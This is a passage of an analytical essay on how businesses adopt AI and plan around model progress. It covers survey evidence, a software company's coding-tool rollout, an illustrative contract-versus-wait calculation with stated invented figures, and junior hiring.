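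These figures aren't directly comparable with older ones because the Bureau broadened its question. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the broader question raised the rate in manufacturing by 159%, an increase that may not reflect any growth in AI use.

Different surveys also give very different answers for the same few months around the end of 2025:

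| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| The same survey, with firms weighted by their number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | 78% |

Allen thinks the surveys' results differ mainly because they represent different mixes of firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ only 27% of workers. That can't explain the whole gap, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the Census answers by employment and gets 32%, still far below 78%. The rest probably comes from what people count as use. Executives may report trivial uses, or feel that they ought to have something to report.

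Much AI use is shallow. Of the firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, and only 12% of workers used generative AI every day in the week before they were surveyed. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. Of the executives' firms, 69% used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

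*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of McKinsey's annual survey, which covered 1,719 people in May and June. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Across companies of all sizes, 80% of respondents said AI made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had added to their company's operating profit, about the same as the year before.

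McKinsey found that nearly three-quarters of the companies that profit most from AI have fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from 92 respondents who rated their own success, and companies that are doing well can more easily afford a redesign. McKinsey also sells advice on redesigning companies.

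Managers seem better at predicting when they will use AI than what it will do for them. Early in 2025, about 9% of firms told the Census Bureau they expected to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about 9% were using it. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but a year later only 14% said it had. A finance director should probably trust her company's rollout date more than its estimate of the savings.

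### From faster coding to finished software

Programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records, so software gives a closer view of what happens after adoption. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues check before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's programmers from January 2024 to April 2026.

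The company reached its target in the tenth month, when pull requests per active programmer were 2.09 times their old level. AI caused only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after the programmer started using AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%, and the rest of the gain came with months of use. Output rose 44% in code projects begun since 2022. It rose 12% in older projects, but that gain is too small to distinguish from zero.

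Reviewers then had to check the extra code. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The company filled the gap with AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from 19% of pull requests to 84%. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Programmers didn't have to undo changes more often than before, but the rate of undone changes would not reveal defects that take years to cause trouble.

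This company had unlimited AI budgets and a keen boss, so its results are closer to the best case than to the average. The rollout wasn't randomised, and other reasonable methods give smaller effects. Most frustratingly for planners, He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models. When they added a fake model release to their statistical test, in a month with no real release, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

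AI tools can increase the amount of code programmers write much more than the amount of software they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matched each one who adopted AI with someone similarly active a year earlier. With the full set of AI tools, programmers saved 180% more code changes, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps didn't rise in any of them.

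Other counts of finished software are also hard to interpret. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) finds that new software packages now get about 13 releases in their first year, up from 6 for packages created in 2014. But the figure had already reached 10 by 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, the output of the next is multiplied by:

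(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the next stage depends on the output it receives, rather than on the human effort added at that stage, and σ is how easily more of that output can replace the effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one half, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, which is about the most that any amount of code could add.

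A company in that position gains almost nothing from a model that writes code faster. But the formula is pessimistic because it holds human reviewers' effort fixed. If people instead spend the time they save on the remaining work, as under Amdahl's law, a company that automated half of its work could double its output. Much of the benefit therefore depends on moving people to the bottleneck, or on a model good enough to do that stage as well. The study also covers only public code, not the software that many companies write for their own use.

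### What AI developers' revenue adds

Surveys that find businesses making shallow use of AI and little profit from it are hard to reconcile with the sales growth of AI model providers. Anthropic's revenue rate grew about sevenfold between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's tripled in a year, while the number of American businesses using AI grew by only about 40%.

Existing users must therefore be spending much more, and the company that He and colleagues studied is an example. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per programmer, while pull requests per programmer rose 1.7-fold. The cost of AI per pull request therefore rose about twelvefold, to roughly $19. An engineer's time costs far more than that, so the spending could still make sense for the company. But an AI developer that used this customer's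 bills to judge how useful its product was would overestimate the growth in output by a factor of twelve.

Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI worth the price, but it doesn't show how much they produce with it or whether they will still pay for it next year. McKinsey's survey found that costs already limit the use of AI at one in five companies.

On this evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the lag, but its length varies widely. At one enthusiastic software company, AI went from writing almost none of the pull requests to about 90% of them in little more than a year, but the company's older code barely benefited. A planner should therefore estimate separately how long AI will take to change each kind of work, perhaps months for new software that a computer can test and many years for medical decisions.

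### Planning around the next model

In his 2024 book *Co-Intelligence*, Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick gives four rules for working with AI, the last of which is to assume that today's AI is the worst you will ever use. This is good advice for people who try a model once, see it fail and never try again. For planning, it sets only a minimum, because it holds whether progress levels off or speeds up. It can also be wrong for a particular customer, because suppliers retire models, raise prices and restrict access. Anthropic, for example, restricted access to its strongest models when the US government asked.

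Product builders go further and advise designing for models that don't exist yet. In April 2024, Sam Altman said on the podcast *20VC* that start-ups could bet either that models would stop improving or that they would keep improving at the same pace. He warned that OpenAI would "steamroll" those that made the first bet. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, recommends building for the model of six months from now. Both men work for companies that profit when customers expect better models, but there is a sound reason for the advice.

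Work that only makes up for a model's weakness loses its value when the weakness disappears. Early language models could read just a few pages at a time, so companies wrote software to cut long documents into pieces and feed the model the right ones. Once models could read a whole book, companies no longer needed much of that software. But a collection of 200 old cases with known correct answers becomes more useful the more often new models come out, because the company can use it to test each new model in an afternoon. Clean data and good customer relations also keep their value whichever model the company uses.

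Waiting for the next model is risky because it may not fix the weakness that matters. Models improved quickly at well-defined software tasks in 2026 but still failed METR's open-ended ones. A company can use its own test cases to check whether new models are fixing the weakness. If the last three models failed on 40%, 20% and 10% of the cases, it makes sense to wait for the next. If all three failed on 40%, the company should build its own fix or give the job to people.

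### A three-year contract, a workaround or a six-month wait

Suppose a company wants AI to process its suppliers' invoices, which today's general models can't do reliably enough. It has three options, and all the figures are invented:

- A supplier offers a finished product on a three-year contract that the company can't cancel. It would save $35,000 a month after fees.
- The company's engineers can build a workaround for $300,000. It takes three months to build, and then saves $40,000 a month.
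- The company can wait six months and then decide. Once general models are good enough, they will save it $60,000 a month, with no contract or workaround.

If the models' time horizon has to double twice before they can do the job, that takes 8 months with a doubling every four months. It takes 16 months in a slowdown, with a doubling every eight months, and perhaps 4 in an acceleration. In a plateau, the models can't do the job within the three years, and the company signs the contract after its wait, for the remaining 30 months. The table shows the total saving over three years.

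| Option | Plateau | Slowdown | Continued progress | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year contract | $1,260,000 | $1,260,000 | $1,260,000 | $1,260,000 |
| Workaround, then the better model | $1,020,000 | $1,420,000 | $1,580,000 | $1,660,000 |
| Wait | $1,050,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,680,000 | $1,800,000 |

The contract is best in a plateau, and waiting is best if progress continues or accelerates. The workaround is best only in a slowdown, because it takes seven and a half months of use to pay for itself. A company that sees only a plateau or continued progress as likely should wait if it gives continued progress more than a one-in-three chance, because waiting loses $210,000 in a plateau but gains $420,000 if progress continues.

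A contract that let the company leave at any time after the first year, for an extra $5,000 a month, would save more than all three options in a slowdown or if progress continues, and as much as waiting in an acceleration. It would save $1,680,000 in a slowdown and $1,800,000 under either continued progress or acceleration. In a plateau it would save $1,080,000, which is $180,000 less than the fixed contract would. A right to the newest models at the same price might do as well. The company that He and colleagues studied stopped using its first AI coding tool, Cursor, after about a year, so a three-year contract for it would have been mostly wasted. AI also makes it easier to do without a supplier. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their company had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools.

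The second planning assumption can reverse the choice. Suppose the company needs a year to prepare its records and staff before it can use a general model, while the contract includes the supplier's help. If progress continues but the company starts preparing only when the model arrives, its savings don't start until month 20 and total $960,000, so it should have signed the contract. If it prepares while it waits, it saves $1,440,000, less the cost of the preparation.

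### Hiring and training

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them. He has since taken this back. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. Training a radiologist takes about five years after medical school, so a hospital that had followed Hinton's advice would have needed years to recover.

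Few employers have made such drastic cuts. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through its training programme, 84% of those using AI reported no change in their workforce, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* finds that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off. Larger cuts may be coming, since 39% of McKinsey's respondents expect AI to shrink their workforce over the next year. If they overestimate as much as last year's respondents did, about 17% will see their workforce shrink because of AI.

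If a firm puts off hiring junior engineers, the ones it hires later will lack the experience they would have gained in the meantime. Suppose a software company will need ten experienced engineers in five years to review what AI writes, and half of its juniors will leave before then. It has to hire 20 juniors now. If it hires only five because AI does the simple coding, it will have two or three reviewers.

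If AI progress plateaus, a company that has cut junior hiring will be short of engineers for ordinary work. If progress continues, the shortage may be worse, because reviewers were in short supply when AI wrote most of the code. A company that keeps hiring juniors will end up with too many only if progress accelerates and AI can also do the reviewing, and it can stop hiring as soon as its own tests show this. A study by He and colleagues found no significant difference between the gains of junior and senior engineers, so it gives no reason to cut juniors first.

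As with software, a training course on the quirks of one model is a workaround and may be out of date within months. Employees will still benefit with later models from learning to describe a task precisely, spot a wrong answer and recognize when a customer needs a person. The engineers in the study needed about nine months of practice with the tools before their output doubled, so a company that waits for a perfect model before giving its staff AI may then wait most of another year for similar gains.
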